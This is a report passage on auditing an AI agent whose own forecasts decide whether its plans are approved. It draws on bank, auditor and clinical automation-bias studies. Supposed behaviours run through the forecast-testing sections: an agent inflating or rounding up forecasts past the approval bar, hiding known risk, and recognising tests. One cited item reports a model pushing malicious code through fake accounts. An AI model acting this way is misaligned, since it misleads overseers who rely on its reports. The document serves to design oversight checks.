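Institutions have relied on forecasters with a stake in the decision for much longer, and economists can compare many of those forecasts with outcomes. Banks are in a similar position to the hospital's agent. Regulators require a bank to fund part of its lending with its owners' money so that it can absorb losses, and they require more for riskier loans. Under model-based rules, the bank estimates the risk with its own model, and a lower estimate reduces how much of its owners' money it needs.

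In *The limits of model-based regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) used records of individual loans to study the introduction of these rules in Germany. Banks systematically under-reported risk, and those that gained more from doing so under-reported it more. This link is important evidence because ordinary modelling errors have no obvious reason to be larger where banks gain more from them.

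An earlier version of *The limits of model-based regulation* reports a gap of 0.5 to 1 percentage points between the default rates that banks predicted and the actual rates. A one-point gap can mean that a bank has understated its risk by half, as when it predicts that 1% of its loans will default and 2% do. Loans made under the new rules defaulted more often than other loans, although the banks' models rated them as safer. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, so they seem to have known about the extra risk even though the estimates they gave the regulator didn't include it.

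Promoters of public works also produce the forecasts used to approve their own projects, and a low cost estimate helps a project get funded. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared estimated and actual costs for 258 transport projects worth US$90 billion. It found that the estimates used to decide whether to build were systematically too low. It concluded that error could not explain the underestimation and that the best explanation was "strategic misrepresentation, that is, lying."

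The reasoning is that random errors should produce overestimates about as often as underestimates, and that forecasters who make honest mistakes should learn from them. But optimism also pushes estimates in one direction. In a later account quoted by Conversable Economist (2021), an economics blog, Flyvbjerg and Bester name over-optimism as the root cause, saying planners repeatedly underestimate the importance of geology, prices and complexity. Sightline, a think tank, says Flyvbjerg blames both optimism and deception, with deception becoming more likely as the political stakes rise.

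Even without optimism or lying, the optimizer's curse would produce overruns if governments funded the projects with the lowest estimates. So the overruns show that approval relied on bad forecasts, but not how many of the forecasters were lying. Larger overruns on politically important projects wouldn't show that either, because those projects may also be harder to estimate. Estimates that the same planners made when they had nothing to gain would be better evidence.

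An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat came close to this. Industrial plants there with high pollution potential had to hire and pay an auditor to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe working with the regulator to change this system for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants. They assigned each of those plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, more accurate auditors also earned more.

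For comparison, the engineers later checked some plants under the old system as well. These are the results for particles in chimney smoke, an important air pollutant:

| Share of readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit | Auditors' reports | Independent checks |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that chose and paid their auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Plants with an assigned auditor | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, the auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, but the engineers found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, and the plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations.

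Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution at plants that had not hired them, so more honest firms joining the new scheme can't fully explain the difference. Duflo and colleagues changed assignment, pay and checking together, so they can't say how much each contributed. Low fees were also part of the problem. Plants under the old system paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that typically cost around 40,000 to do properly, which suggests that some auditors never took all the readings.

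Credit ratings show a similar pattern. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of one rating agency in which the team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team that dealt with new business. They also cite a study that compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the first agency had more business at stake.

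### Comparing forecasts with and without approval at stake

The hospital can run its own version of these comparisons by giving two fresh copies of the agent the same plan and files. It tells one that approval depends on the forecast, and the other that the manager has already approved the plan and needs the number to schedule staff. If the difference between the paired forecasts has a standard deviation of 10 points across plans, the average difference over 100 plans has a standard error of 1 point. Average forecasts of 97% with approval at stake and 90% without would then be strong evidence that the stakes affect the forecast.

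The stated purpose may itself affect the forecast. An agent might forecast cautiously for a staffing decision because having too few staff on the night would cause serious problems. The hospital should try several purposes and check the forecasts against outcomes. If 90% of the plans succeed, the staffing forecast, made without approval at stake, was accurate. If 97% succeed, the agent was too cautious about staffing and didn't inflate its forecast for approval.

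Even if the comparison finds no difference, the agent may still be shaping its forecasts to win approval. Training may have taught it to give high forecasts in every situation, so it answers 97% to both questions. It may also recognise the comparison as a test, which even specialists find hard to rule out. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in replays of the hacking incident, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the reason was better training or awareness of being tested. Forecasts from the hospital's ordinary work are less likely to look like a test. These include forecasts for plans the manager has to carry out regardless, such as a legally required update.

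### Looking for forecasts just above the bar

The Gujarat auditors' readings were concentrated just below the legal limit, where a plant passes without looking suspiciously clean. Inflated forecasts should collect just above the approval bar for the same reason. Suppose the hospital requires 95%, and its agent submits 100 plans with these invented results:

| Stated chance of success | Plans | Succeeded |
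|---|---|---|
| 89–91% | 22 | Not carried out |
| 92–94% | 4 | Not carried out |
| 95–97% | 58 | 46 |
| 98–100% | 16 | 15 |

Only 4 plans fall just below the bar and 58 just above it. That alone doesn't prove misreporting, because an honest agent might keep improving each plan until its forecast reaches 95% and then stop. Duflo and colleagues considered a similar explanation, that plants were cleaning their emissions just enough to pass. They ruled it out because independent checks showed that the true readings did not cluster just below the limit.

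The hospital can use outcomes in the same way. If the forecasts just above the bar were accurate, about 2 of the 58 plans would fail, but 12 did. Selection could still explain the extra failures, because lucky revisions also raise the forecast. To separate selection from deliberate rounding up, the hospital could ask a fresh copy of the agent, which doesn't know the bar, to forecast the final version of each plan. This would remove both the luck in the earlier forecasts and any deliberate rounding up, so a second fresh copy that does know the bar should forecast the same plans. If the second copy's forecasts are higher, that suggests the bar itself is affecting them.

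Looking for a cluster of forecasts near the approval bar misses an agent that adds seven points to every forecast, because that shifts the whole distribution without creating a cluster. It also misses inflation that carries a forecast far past the bar. The method requires many plans and finely graded forecasts. If an agent only reports 90%, 95% or 99%, a cluster at 95% may just result from rounding.

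### Checking related forecasts and actions

Forecasts of related outcomes must be consistent with each other. If every booking survives intact and none is duplicated, the row count must match, so the first outcome can't be more likely than the second. It should usually be less likely, because the count can match even when bookings are missing. An agent that always gives the same probability for both may be predicting what the data manager will see instead of what will happen to the bookings.

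Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing two nearly identical cases of tampering, only one of which is obvious. The hospital could damage two copies of a database in the same way but disclose the damage in the manager's summary of only one. The agent could still find the damage to the other copy in the tables it reads. If the forecast drops only when the manager can see the damage, the agent may be reporting what the manager would believe. It may also have missed the damage in the tables, so the auditor should check whether it works around the damaged entries when it runs the migration on that copy.

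An agent's decisions can also reveal information that it left out of its forecast, as the German banks' interest rates did. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) turns this into a statistical test. The researchers ask a model for a probability, then present the same case in a separate conversation and ask it to choose an action. They predict the real outcome from the stated probability alone, then from the probability and the action together. If the stated probability reflects all the information the model is using, adding the action shouldn't improve the prediction.

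Return to the 100 plans that all had a forecast of 97%, of which 90 succeeded. Suppose the hospital asks the agent, in separate conversations, how many hours to reserve for repairs after each one:

| Time the agent reserved | Plans | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Extra hours for repairs | 30 | 9 (30%) |
| The usual hours | 70 | 1 (1%) |

The agent had information that distinguished risky plans from safe ones, but its forecasts didn't include it. The data manager can use the requested repair time as a warning without knowing why. The result can't show whether the agent hid the information to win approval or was just bad at turning it into a probability. Repeating the test with no approval at stake would help, because if the forecasts then included the information, that would suggest misreporting.

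Such gaps are more common in some models than in others. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred models' beliefs from many different answers about the same case, then measured how much of those beliefs' predictive power a single stated probability could recover. The best models' stated probabilities recovered over 90%. Weaker models' stated probabilities recovered much less, and their actions fitted their inferred beliefs less well, so inconsistency in a weak model is poor evidence of misreporting.

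A consistent agent can still be wrong or misleading. If it gave the same inflated estimate for every related question and reserved only the usual hours for repairs, it would pass all of these checks. The hospital would then have to rely on outcomes that don't depend on the agent's reports, such as the records officer's comparison with the sealed backup.

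## How far clinicians follow machine predictions

An inflated forecast does harm only if the reviewer relies on it, so the hospital also needs to know how far the data manager follows the agent's numbers. Researchers have direct evidence of this kind of reliance in medicine, because they can give doctors cases with known answers and choose whether the machine prediction shown with each case is right or wrong.

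### How experiments isolate reliance

Suppose doctors judge 80% of cases correctly when the machine's advice is right and 50% when it is wrong. The 30-point gap shows that the advice affects them, but not how much harm the wrong advice does. Wrong advice lowers their accuracy by 25 points if they would have been right 75% of the time with no advice, but by only 5 points if they would have been right 55% of the time. In the second case, most of the gap comes from the benefit of good advice. Experiments therefore also need to measure how accurate doctors are without advice.

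These studies also need to use the same cases in each condition. Machines tend to go wrong on hard cases, which doctors might misjudge even without advice. One solution is to show each case to some doctors with correct advice and to others with wrong advice.

Agreement with a wrong machine doesn't prove reliance either. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports an experiment in which 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant suggested diagnoses in every consultation, but the doctors could see them only in a randomly chosen set of about half. When the main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if the suggestion was visible and 38.8% of the time if it was hidden, so many of the shared mistakes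 would probably have happened anyway. The 17-point difference is the estimate of reliance, and with so few doctors it could still be due to chance. Visible suggestions also raised the share of consultations in which the doctor listed the correct diagnosis from 62.3% to 74.6%.

Automation bias can cause two kinds of error, which need to be measured separately. A person may accept an incorrect machine output (an error of *following*) or overlook a problem, such as a damaged table, because the machine didn't flag it (an error of *missing*).

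### Following wrong advice

In the best-known experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a finding is. Each mammogram came with a grade supposedly suggested by an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

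A newer experiment used percentage estimates, which are more like the hospital's forecasts. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 trainee radiologists in Turkey 15 written breast-imaging cases, each with an "AI estimated malignancy risk". Each case had two versions, one with a sound estimate and one with an estimate 33 to 80 percentage points away from it, and each trainee saw only one version. They then chose between a biopsy, more imaging, an early follow-up and ordinary annual screening.

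| Readers | Correct with right advice | Correct with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues: inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: junior trainees | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Senior trainees | 90.7% | 89.3% |

Experience protected the Turkish seniors almost completely, but it protected the most experienced radiologists in the German-led study only partly. The Turkish seniors seem to have recognised the wrong estimates. Their median confidence in the AI's number was 5 out of 5 for sound estimates and 1 for wrong ones, compared with 4 and 3 for the juniors. Some of the wrong estimates were so far off that they would be hard for a trained reader to miss. The error in a forecast of 97% when the truth is 85% would be much harder to notice.

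The most worrying result for plan approval is that junior clinicians chose the right next step 48% of the time when the AI wrongly gave a cancer a reassuring estimate, compared with 92% when the estimate was sound. Senior clinicians' accuracy did not fall.

Neither experiment included unaided readings, so the gaps combine the harm of bad advice with the benefit of good advice. The juniors were also less skilled to begin with, and put only 44% of the cancers in the right BI-RADS group even when the estimates were sound. The advice was wrong far more often than in most clinical systems, as Sánchez (2026) points out about the 2023 study in *Augmentation or erosion?*, and readers' mistakes didn't affect any patients. The effect in practice could be smaller, because doctors take more care with real patients, or larger, because people who rarely see an error have less reason to look for one.

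Other experiments also found that wrong AI output can sway clinicians. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, on brain scans. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of the scans with false alarms as unremarkable when they read them without AI, but only 23.3% when they could see the alarms. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable either way. In a Milan experiment reported by AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, radiologists followed deliberately wrong advice in about a third of cases. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 223 health professionals in which accuracy was lower with wrong AI advice than with no advice.

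Wrong advice may mislead clinicians about as much when it comes from a person as when it comes from a machine. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed to either an "AI system" or a "human expert", and it harmed their accuracy about equally. If that holds more widely, having a consultant sign the forecast wouldn't solve the hospital's problem.

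Teaching doctors about AI doesn't reliably prevent the problem either. In summer 2025, Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

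Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval, 8 to 20). If the scores average all six cases and the errors affected only the three flawed ones, the loss on those three was about 28 points. The gap appeared even though consulting the AI was optional. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the physicians consulted it. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the training may still have reduced the harm.

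### Partly following a wrong number

A prediction can change people's decisions even when they don't fully accept it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they estimated again with predictions from a real AI model, which was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. They had limited time for half of the images in each round.

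One way to measure reliance on a number is the *weight of advice*:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it. If a pathologist first estimates 20%, the AI predicts 40% and the pathologist settles on 30%, the weight is 0.5. In the experiment, the AI's prediction influenced the final estimate almost as much as the expert's own first estimate did.

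Giving a good adviser's estimate the same weight as one's own is often sensible, but it can move a correct judgement to the wrong side of a threshold. The experiment used a threshold of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells for a certain genetic test. If the true figure is 20%, the pathologist in the example was correctly below the threshold until the prediction moved the estimate above it. The same could happen at the hospital's approval threshold of 95%. A data manager who privately estimates 92%, sees a forecast of 99% and averages the two arrives at 95.5%.

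In about 7% of the aided estimates, an expert who had been right without the AI was wrong after seeing its incorrect prediction. Time pressure didn't make these errors more frequent, but it made them larger. Overall, the AI made the experts more accurate.

The 7% can't be compared directly with the much larger falls in the mammography experiment, because the two figures have different denominators. Rosbach and colleagues divided by all the aided estimates, including those where the AI was right. Suppose the AI is wrong in 20 of 100 cases and the expert alone would have been right in 14 of those 20. If the expert follows the AI in 7 of the 14, the rate is 7% of all cases but half of the cases where following the AI could do harm. Some of the 7% may also have nothing to do with the AI, since a pathologist who looks at the same image twice can give two different estimates.

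### Missing what the machine did not flag

A flawed plan usually reaches the reviewer because the forecast failed to flag it, so misses are the errors that matter most for plan approval. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) measured them directly. Ten readers from England's breast-screening service, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they judged them again with a commercial AI system that marks suspicious areas. The researchers had chosen many cases that the system got wrong, including 14 cancers that it failed to mark.

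The median reader caught 71% of those 14 cancers without AI and 39% with it. The same people read the same images both times, so the difficulty of the cases can't explain the drop. With AI, the readers also made slightly fewer fixations per second on these images (0.44 instead of 0.47).

Readers did better with the AI even on the 14 healthy cases it wrongly marked as suspicious, correctly clearing 39% of them with it and 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one example, in which the AI had marked areas of a healthy breast with suspicion scores of 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something as suspicious when reading alone, but only two did with the AI. Perhaps the low scores reassured readers.

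Both results could also be explained by readers becoming less willing to call women back in the second round, which would have led them to miss more cancers and clear more healthy women. Everyone read without AI first, so the order of the rounds could have contributed. The readers' results on the 26 cancers that the AI did mark offer a way to check this, because readers who were generally reluctant to recall women would have caught fewer of those cancers too.

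The researchers advise makers of these systems to reduce missed cancers first, since readers can dismiss false alarms. But readers took longer over cases with more marks, spending 25 seconds on a case with none and 34 seconds on one with four or more. Similarly, an agent that attached twenty warnings to every migration would mention the damaged table, but the data manager would need time to check all twenty.

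### Ignoring good advice

Doctors can also lose accuracy by giving a good prediction too little weight. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly gave half of 50 physicians access to GPT-4 for difficult written cases. According to Sánchez, the median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those with only conventional resources, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 working alone scored 92%.

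Some physicians may have seen the right answers and rejected them, while others may have asked poor questions and never received the answer that the model could have given. The trial didn't measure which happened. A data manager, by contrast, receives the forecast without having to ask for it.

In an experiment published in 2023, Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues had professional radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their assessments, but on average the predictions did not. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own reading. They also treated the two as independent evidence, although both came from the same image. The researchers concluded that, unless these errors can be corrected, it is usually better to give a case to either the radiologist or the AI than to have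 one assist the other.

A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, described in the trade magazine Medical Economics, similarly found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone. The magazine also reports that about three quarters of studies on the subject find some *algorithm aversion*, a tendency to override a program's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. The tendency is strongest among highly trained experts.

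These findings are compatible with the experiments on wrong advice. A doctor may reject a correct prediction that contradicts a firm first impression, then accept a wrong one in a case where they have not formed an impression. Average accuracy can hide both habits. An auditor should measure separately how often a reviewer accepts bad advice and how often they reject good advice, because telling the reviewer to "trust the AI less" would reduce the first error and increase the second.

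### Doctors who approve an AI's diagnosis and plan

In all of these studies, the doctor does the work and the machine assists. Plan approval reverses these roles. So does an experiment with AMIE, Google's medical conversation system, reported in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). The AI interviewed an actor playing a patient but gave no medical advice. It then wrote a clinical note with a diagnosis and a management plan, and drafted a message to the patient. An experienced doctor read the note and message, edited them if necessary, and either approved the message or asked for a follow-up consultation.

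For comparison, two groups of clinicians did the AI's job in the same 60 scenarios. One group was early-career doctors, and the other was nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who often work under a doctor's supervision. The overseeing doctors didn't know who had written each draft.

| Result | AI | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer approved the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80% |
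| Overseer's edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20% |
| Leading diagnosis was correct, as graded by an AI | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |

The overseers judged that about 40% of the sections, across all three groups, needed a clinically important edit, so they weren't simply approving what they saw. But on the AI's cases, independent doctors found that the edits improved the diagnosis in 4 of the 60 scenarios and made it worse in 13. Effort and frequent changes are therefore poor evidence that a review is working. If the hospital's data manager amends half of the agent's plans, someone still has to check whether the amended plans work better than the originals.

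The high approval rate is hard to interpret. Most of the AI's diagnoses were right, so a good overseer should approve most of its messages, and the overseers approved just as many from the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Yet the independent doctors judged the overseer's decision appropriate in only half of the AI's cases. Their usual complaint was that the overseer hadn't edited the notes properly. The management plans were also weaker than the diagnoses, since on average they contained only 38.5% of the next steps that the scenario's designers expected. (The human groups managed 33% to 34%, so the list was demanding.)

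The overseers had a full transcript of the interview, an advantage the data manager often lacks. In one case, the AI left the patient's upper right abdominal pain out of its note and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. Someone reading only the note would have found the reasoning sensible. Vedadi and colleagues report that overseers consistently corrected invented or misremembered details. This finding comes from a qualitative review, not a count of planted errors, so the experiment can't provide a catch rate.

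Disagreement between doctors may account for some of the apparently harmful edits. Some overseers edited with billing in mind or to shorten a long note, and the independent doctors may not have valued those changes. The work was also tiring, although it took about 40% less of a doctor's time than a full text consultation in an earlier study. In interviews, overseers said they wanted more ways to contact the patient directly. A reviewer who can only approve a plan or send it back may approve one they would have changed after asking the patient another question.

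### Where AI support has helped

The strongest favourable evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI support. In the ordinary procedure, two radiologists read every mammogram. With AI support, about 90% of examinations went to a single reader assisted by the AI, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. Sánchez brings together the main results:

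| Result | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists also did 44% fewer readings. The second row matters most for missed cancers, because if the AI had made readers careless about unmarked cancers, more of those cancers should have appeared before the next screening. Slightly fewer appeared, though the uncertainty range runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

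This doesn't contradict the English experiment, because the damage depends on how often the AI misses a cancer. Suppose readers catch 71% of the cancers the AI misses when they work without it, and 39% when they use it. If the AI misses 35 of every 100 cancers, as in that deliberately difficult set, readers who use it miss about 11 more. If it misses 10, they miss about 3 more, and the extra cancers it helps them find can easily outweigh that loss. As with the break-even calculation for forecasts, an accurate enough machine can improve the result even when people check less carefully.

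A study of 463,094 women in Germany's screening programme also reported gains. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and called back about the same share of women. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes the safeguards around the software. Two radiologists read each examination independently, and if either finds it suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist.

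In a randomised trial of 685 people having colonoscopies, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients when software marked possible growths in real time, compared with 40.4% without the software.

Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, tested a chatbot in a trial of 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two busy hospitals in western China. Before the appointment, the chatbot interviewed two thirds of the patients and wrote the specialist a report with a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. Specialists spent about 15 seconds reading each report. Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes for patients who used the chatbot without staff help and 4.4 minutes for patients who had not used it.

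The researchers then checked whether the specialists were copying the chatbot's reports. They trained a classifier to tell notes written after a chatbot report from notes written without one, and it did hardly better than chance. They also detected no difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is good evidence against wholesale copying in a real clinic, where doctors had strong reasons to save time.

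The trial is weaker evidence that the specialists would catch a wrong report. The reports and the specialists' notes agreed on the diagnosis in 66.7% of cases and openly disagreed in only a few per cent. In the rest, the notes left the diagnosis blank. If the chatbot usually reaches the diagnosis the specialist would have reached alone, the notes will look the same whether or not the specialist relied on it. Only cases where the chatbot was wrong could show whether the specialist relied on it, and the trial didn't include any planted errors.

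### What separates the gains from the losses

Sánchez suggests that people benefit when they can easily check the machine's output. A mark on a mammogram directs a radiologist to a particular spot, and a second look is often enough to accept or dismiss it. But checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose takes much the same reasoning as making it. No trial has tested this explanation directly.

Much of the evidence fits the idea that clinicians are more likely to follow a wrong prediction when it is hard to check. In the 2023 mammography experiment, the radiologists received a finished grade and often followed it when it was wrong. In the English experiment, readers dismissed false marks but overlooked unmarked cancers, where they had no mark to check. The aneurysm study is an exception. Its false alarms were marked on the scan but still misled beginners, because a mark is easy to check only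 for someone who knows what an aneurysm looks like.

A forecast of 97% resembles the finished grade, because the data manager can check it only by repeating the work behind it. A list of three tables that contain dates in an old format is more like the mark, because the manager could open one of them and look at the dates. Even then, the list would draw attention away from a fourth table that it missed.

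The successful screening programmes also track outcomes. By contrast, hundreds of US hospitals installed a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that a later study of 38,455 hospital stays found that the model missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors who routinely used the model had not noticed these failures, because they saw its alerts one patient at a time. A data manager who approves one plan at a time is no more likely to notice that a forecaster is poor.

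### Whether doctors lose skill

Relying on the machine could also weaken reviewers' own judgement, which would matter whenever the machine is wrong or unavailable. The main direct evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish colonoscopy centres. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after.

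Before the introduction, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards, they found one in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients. The drop persisted after the researchers adjusted for other measured differences.

Medical Economics presents this loss of skill as an established pattern among colonoscopy doctors. Sánchez disagrees and calls it an early signal from a single study. Nobody assigned the periods at random, and a change in the season or the mix of patients could have lowered the rate. Patients examined without AI after a centre introduces it may also differ from those examined before. The study covered only the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced, so it can't show whether the change lasted. It also can't show whether the doctors had lost an ability or were just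 paying less attention on days without the software. Tracking the same months at similar centres that had not yet introduced AI would rule out some of these explanations.

People who start their careers with AI may face a different problem. Liu and colleagues distinguish losing a skill from *never-skilling*, or never acquiring it because the machine did the hard part from the start. They raise this mainly as a concern about medical training and don't measure how often it happens. At the hospital, it would apply to a new data manager who has never judged a migration without seeing the agent's forecast. In the Turkish experiment, the junior trainees, who had little experience to weigh against the AI's percentage, were the ones who followed it to the wrong decision.

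## How far forecasters and users of AI agents follow machine predictions

Clinical experiments measure how doctors use a prediction about one patient. The data manager's job also resembles forecasting events with an AI assistant's help and deciding whether an AI agent may go ahead with a plan or a command, both of which researchers have studied.

### Forecasting with a good or a bad assistant

In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) asked 991 people recruited online to forecast six numbers about five weeks ahead, including how many migrants would reach Europe across the Mediterranean in December 2023. Everyone had a chat assistant and had to use it at least once.

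The researchers assigned the assistants at random. One was GPT-4-Turbo instructed to reason like a superforecaster. Another was the same model instructed to be overconfident and to ignore base rates (how often similar things have happened before). The control group had an older, weaker model that was told not to give forecasts. When the researchers asked the assistants directly, the superforecaster version overestimated the migrant arrivals by 20% and the overconfident version by 471%.

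Even so, both assistants helped. On a scale that makes the six questions comparable, the average error was 0.89 in the control group, 0.68 with the good assistant and 0.64 with the poor one. The difference between the good and poor assistants could be due to chance.

One question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, complicates this result because many people may have confused that figure with the price of a bitcoin. Without this question, the average errors were 0.67 for the control group, 0.40 with the good assistant and 0.47 with the poor one. The researchers decided to exclude it only after seeing the data, so these figures are less reliable than the planned analysis.

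Without the Bitcoin question, the error of each group's median forecast was 0.15 for the control group, 0.11 with the good assistant and 0.28 with the poor one. The poor assistant made the typical individual more accurate but nearly doubled the error of the group's median. Perhaps it prevented wild guesses but biased everyone's forecasts in the same direction, so that their errors no longer cancelled out. This finding is tentative, because the poor assistant's group had the best median when all six questions were included. If it holds, five managers who have all read the same forecast are a weaker check than five who haven't.

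We can't tell from the experiment how closely people followed the assistant's numbers, because nobody recorded a forecast before using the assistant. The control group also had an AI model, so there was no comparison with people working alone. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that the experiment doesn't isolate why the assistance helped. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers and uncertainty made people think more carefully.

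A newer pilot study found that AI helped some forecasters and may have harmed others. Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, put people in teams of three and asked each person for their own probabilities for events that were also traded on Polymarket, a betting market. Ming then grouped those who had an AI model by how they had used it.

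| How the forecast was made | People | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| AI models alone, average of four | None | 0.055 |
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| People who used the AI to check their own guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |

The people who used AI to check a guess scored worse than they would have by answering 50% to every question, which scores 0.25. Ming's notes suggest that they used the model to support their own reasoning rather than challenge it. A data manager who already thinks a plan looks fine and reads the 97% forecast as confirmation is doing much the same.

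The two smallest groups had only nine people each, and teammates had discussed the questions together, so their results aren't independent. Ming also didn't assign people to ways of working. Those who reasoned back and forth scored higher on curiosity and intellectual humility, and they might have forecast well however they worked. Their average was slightly worse than the betting market's 0.035, though Ming describes them as matching or beating the market.

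### People with AI against the better of the two

People can forecast better with an AI's help than without it and still do worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did not outperform whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

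*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of the same experiments, argues that most of them gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Humans and AI together did somewhat better in studies that told people the outcomes. AI explanations were associated with better results when people also received this feedback, and with worse results when they didn't. Other differences between the studies could explain these patterns. The data manager gets little feedback of this kind, because outcomes may take months to appear and refused plans have none.

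Businesses face a similar choice when planners use AI forecasts of demand. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes a field study in which AI support gave a bakery more accurate sales forecasts and less waste, but also lower sales. A shop that bakes fewer loaves will throw fewer away, but it may sell out sooner. A better forecast can therefore lead to a decision that is worse on a measure the business cares about. The paper also reports that, in retail more broadly, fully automated forecasts do best over short periods with high uncertainty.

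### Why adding a person can lower accuracy

Suppose the agent's forecasts of downtime are typically wrong by 1 hour and the data manager's by 3 hours, and neither is biased. If their errors are unrelated and the manager averages the two forecasts, the result is typically wrong by about 1.6 hours, which is better than the manager's own forecast but worse than the agent's.

The general formula shows how much weight the manager's forecast deserves. Let *m* be the agent's typical error, *h* the manager's, *r* the correlation between their errors and *w* the weight on the manager's forecast:

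combined error² = (1 − *w*)²*m*² + *w*²*h*² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*rmh*

If the errors are unrelated, the best weight for the manager's forecast is 10%, which reduces the typical error from 1 hour to 0.95. Any weight above 20% is worse than ignoring the forecast. People may find it hard to give a forecast so little weight, since the pathologists described earlier weighted an AI's number about the same as their own.

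The manager's forecast can improve the result only if *r* is less than *m*/*h*, which is one third here. If the manager knows the database mainly through the agent's description, their errors could easily be more correlated than that, in which case the manager's forecast should get no weight.

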